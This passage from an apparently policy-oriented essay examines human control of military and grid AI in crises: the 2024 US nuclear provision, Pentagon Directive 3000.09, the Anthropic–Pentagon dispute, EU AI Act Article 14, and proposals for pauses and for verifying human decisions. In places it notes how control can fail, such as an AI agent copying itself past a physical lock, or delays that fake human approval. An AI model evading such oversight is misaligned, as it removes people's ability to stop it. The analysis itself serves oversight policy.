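Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still shape what other countries buy and build, but a mediator could not invoke it in a crisis between any two of the three.

### American law and the Pentagon's directive

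The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects the end of the missile timeline, when crews authenticate the order and launch. It does much less to protect the minutes in which the president decides, when AI could shape what the president believes. The provision is also a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

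The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One safeguard might be a second warning source that doesn't share software with the first and is read by officers who haven't yet seen the AI's conclusion. Petrov had something close to this, because the ground radars could contradict the satellites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes that every nuclear-armed country review its own systems with AI in mind. These fail-safe reviews are meant to find ways a false warning, an accident or an unauthorised person could lead to a launch. A government can do this alone and keep the results secret, so it doesn't need to trust its rival.

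For other weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 version, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the armed forces, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. It doesn't require a human in the loop, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

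The directive is stricter about procedure. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. Few other rules connect a person's authority to a time limit.

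That limit could matter a great deal to a mediator. A commander might send a drone to attack any enemy radar it finds in a certain area over the next six hours. The commander exercises human judgment only at the start, so if the two governments agree to a ceasefire in the second hour, that judgment is out of date and somebody has to contact the drone to stop it. A limit of 30 minutes would make a mediator's success depend much less on a working radio link.

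The directive also has two exceptions that matter in a fast crisis. It doesn't require the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, and it doesn't apply to cyber weapons. An AI agent's cyberattack on a rival's power grid would therefore fall outside the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

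In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude the US military was already using, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose and, when the two couldn't agree, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the company's role in defence work.

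Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should set limits on the military. It also argued that it couldn't depend on a product whose maker might interfere during an operation.

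Courts have split over designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

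During the dispute, a defence official told the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon had asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested the Pentagon call the company to work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to allow Claude's use in missile defence. Whoever is right, a supplier's permission would be useless as a safeguard if the military had to ask for it after the launch. The two sides would have to settle such a use in the contract, along with the uses that remain forbidden.

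A contract also does little to reassure an enemy. China can't read the Pentagon's agreements or see which model is running, and the Pentagon could buy another company's model with fewer limits. Even if the Pentagon is right that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a model, those leaders may be wrong about what it can do. The supplier knows things about the model's failures that officers don't, so a rule could require suppliers to disclose test results without giving them a veto.

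### Rules for power grids and other infrastructure

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed binding rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

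These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, tools intended solely for cybersecurity also don't count as safety components, so the software most likely to defend a power company's network against an attacker's AI may fall outside Article 14.

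The article sets no minimum time for a human decision, so it wouldn't guarantee operators more than the 90 seconds of the Iberian cascade. The law requires the system to halt in a "safe state", but using a stop button on an AI controller that is holding the voltage down could make the emergency worse. A grid company would need a simpler automatic controller to take over, and operators who had practised the handover.

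Cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and several allies gave more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as valves and circuit switches. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, test AI before connecting it, and prepare to run the plant without it. They think large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for such equipment. They also favour sending data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI access to the network, which limits the damage a faulty or hacked model can do.

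This guidance is voluntary, but it may protect people better than a requirement for approval, because a model that can't send commands back to the controls can't act before anyone notices. The drawback is that the model can't respond quickly, because an operator has to read its warning and then operate the controls.

Neither set of rules provides a way to talk to the attacker. If two countries' AI agents are fighting inside the same electricity network, a supervisor whose stop button works perfectly can still halt only the defender's agent. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing might give those two countries a way to talk, if the operator can get a report to the person on the line quickly enough.

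### Proposals for giving people more time

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries signed that agreement after years of their warships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. Under it, ships stopped simulating attacks by pointing their weapons at the other side's vessels, and naval officers met every year to review complaints.

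A version for autonomous systems would set rules for how drones and robotic ships behave near each other. Horowitz and Scharre hoped it would prevent some accidents and make it clearer whether a person had intended a machine's action. In the invented crisis over the Chinese ship, such a rule could have forbidden an escort to point its fire-control radar at the approaching aircraft on a machine's recommendation alone. The other side can observe a breach with its own sensors, without reading any code. The yearly meetings might be just as valuable, because they let officers from each side learn how the other's systems behave before they need to vouch for them.

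The two governments could go further by agreeing in peacetime that when either requests a pause over the incident channel, both will hold their offensive AI agents for an hour. As in the simulated Taiwan crisis, the pause would have to cover cyberattacks already under way. Defences against incoming weapons would keep working, and each side could request only a few pauses a month, so that neither could stall the other indefinitely. Pakistan needed 16 days to arrange a truce between Washington and Tehran, partly because it had to negotiate the pause itself. With a standing agreement, a mediator would only have to persuade one side to request a pause.

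Another proposal requires human approval only for irreversible actions. If an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing every action would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 40 of the actions are irreversible, one person can review them in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Officers who make 40 decisions a day are also less likely to approve actions without examining them than officers who make hundreds.

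Deciding which actions belong on the list is difficult. An operator who points a radar at an aircraft can easily turn it away, but the pilot's response may be harder to undo. In 2003, an American F-16 pilot reacted to a radar by firing on a Patriot battery. The list should therefore include any step that the other side could reasonably mistake for the start of an attack. Governments would also have to revise it as they learn how rival systems react.

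A fourth idea is to make systems slower by default in a crisis, whereas armed forces normally raise their readiness as tension grows. A higher alert level would switch AI agents from acting under supervision to waiting for approval, except when defending people against weapons already in flight. The proposal targets the period when a false alarm is hardest to dismiss. But changing settings under stress is also dangerous, as the accidental Patriot launch at Karbala showed. Crews would have to practise using the slower setting in peacetime, and the display would have to show clearly which setting was active.

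The table rates the main measures against the four conditions an intermediary needs. The ratings are judgments, and each proposal's rating assumes that both sides adopt it.

| Measure | Time | Understanding | Trust from both sides | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 nuclear promise | None guaranteed | Not covered | Low, since nobody checks it | Leaders keep the final decision |
| Incident channel | Saves time on contact | Depends on who answers | Could grow with routine use | None over weapons |
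| Directive 3000.09 | Limits how long a weapon may act | Testing and training | Low, since rivals can't check it | Strong, but on one side only |
| Article 14 | None guaranteed | Strong on paper | Doesn't apply between enemies | Operators can stop the system |
| Incidents agreement | Some, by preventing clashes | Better, through regular meetings | Fairly good, since breaches are visible | Weak once fighting starts |
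| Pre-agreed pause | Strong | Not covered | Depends on checking that both stopped | Strong while both comply |
| Approval for irreversible actions | More for each decision | Better, with fewer cases | Low without inspection | Strong, if the list is right |
| Slower crisis settings | Strong | More chance to check facts | Partly visible in behaviour | Strong, but easy to reverse |

No measure does well on all four, so governments would need to combine them. A pause and an incidents agreement complement each other well, because the pause gives a mediator time and the agreement provides people on both sides who already know how the systems work.

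### Whether human approval would leave a country exposed

Many officers would object that an enemy won't wait for human approval. Suppose 40 drones will reach a warship in one minute, and five officers each need ten seconds to approve a shot. They can approve 30 shots in time, so ten drones get through. If the enemy's ships fire without approval, the navy with the more careful rule loses more sailors. A government that expected this would either refuse the rule or abandon it as soon as a war began.

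The objection holds for this kind of defence. A captain can instead approve a mode, for example by letting the ship's guns shoot down anything that approaches fast from one direction for the next ten minutes. The captain judges whether the ship is under attack, and the machine handles each target. Directive 3000.09 already treats such systems more leniently. The risk, as the Patriot losses show, is that friendly or civilian aircraft may enter the zone while the machine is operating in this mode.

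Using a machine to defend against an attack doesn't mean a machine should also decide to retaliate. A drone over one's own ship must be shot down within a minute, but there is usually time for a person to decide whether to bomb the port it was launched from. The exception is when the enemy could destroy the retaliating force before it fires, as with missiles in silos.

The worry that rivals won't match a rule also applies more to some rules than to others. A navy that pauses its drones when its enemy doesn't can lose the battle. But keeping people in charge of a nuclear launch protects a country from its own false alarms, whatever its rival does. If there were one false alarm a year, as the Petrov example assumes, a system that launched on every alarm would probably start a nuclear war by mistake within a year or two. A government would therefore be foolish to build such a system just because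 an enemy had.

Some leaders might still see an advantage in using AI to make nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make such threats more effective, and their survey of British politicians is consistent with this. A rival can respond by making its own forces harder to destroy and by saying in advance that it will treat a machine's threat no differently from a leader's, though neither step removes the temptation. Some measures, such as pauses and slower settings for offensive agents, do put the more careful side at risk. The sides would have to adopt these together, with each free to leave if the other does, so it is important for each to find out whether the other is complying.

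### Why it is hard to verify that a person decided

Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could count missiles and bombers. These are large, and a country needs months or years to build more. Inspectors checking whether a human makes a decision would have no similar object to count. As with the Altius drone, a government could remove the person from the decision by changing a setting after the inspectors had left.

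Response time can rule out human approval but cannot confirm it. If a drone fleet responds to an attack within half a second, no person approved the response. If it responds after 45 seconds, a person may have approved it, or an engineer may have programmed the software to wait. A government that wanted to look careful could easily add such a delay.

Even proof that a person pressed the button would not show whether that person made the decision. According to *+972 Magazine*, Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender proposed, mainly to check that it was a man. A camera in the room would have shown a human in the loop each time, but to judge whether the officers were making the decisions, an inspector would have to see what information they had, how often they rejected recommendations, and whether those rejections were sensible.

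Inspectors could insert false alarms into exercises to test officers' judgment as well as their presence. Counting button presses cannot test judgment. If officers would wrongly approve one false alarm in ten, 20 independent trials would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one such mistake. But officers who know they are being watched will be more alert than usual. The inspectors would also learn how the country detects and responds to attacks, which its enemy would like to know. A neutral body would therefore have to run the tests and report only whether the officers had passed.

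Engineers could also separate the AI from the weapon with a physical lock that opens only when two people turn keys, and inspectors could check and seal it. The AI could still recommend an attack but couldn't carry one out by itself. This would suit a few large weapons better than thousands of cheap drones, and it wouldn't prevent cyberattacks, because an agent can copy itself to a machine with no lock.

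To help after an incident, each side could keep a log of what its AI recommended, what the officer saw and when the officer responded. Every hour, it could send a neutral body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the log. If a government rewrote its log after a disaster, the code would no longer match, but this check wouldn't detect entries that were false when they were recorded.

The log would also come too late to help in many crises if inspectors could open it only afterwards. Governments could let the neutral body read a few minutes of the log as soon as one side reported an accident over the incident channel. The body would then have some evidence for telling the other side, before the pause ended, whether a person had ordered the strike.
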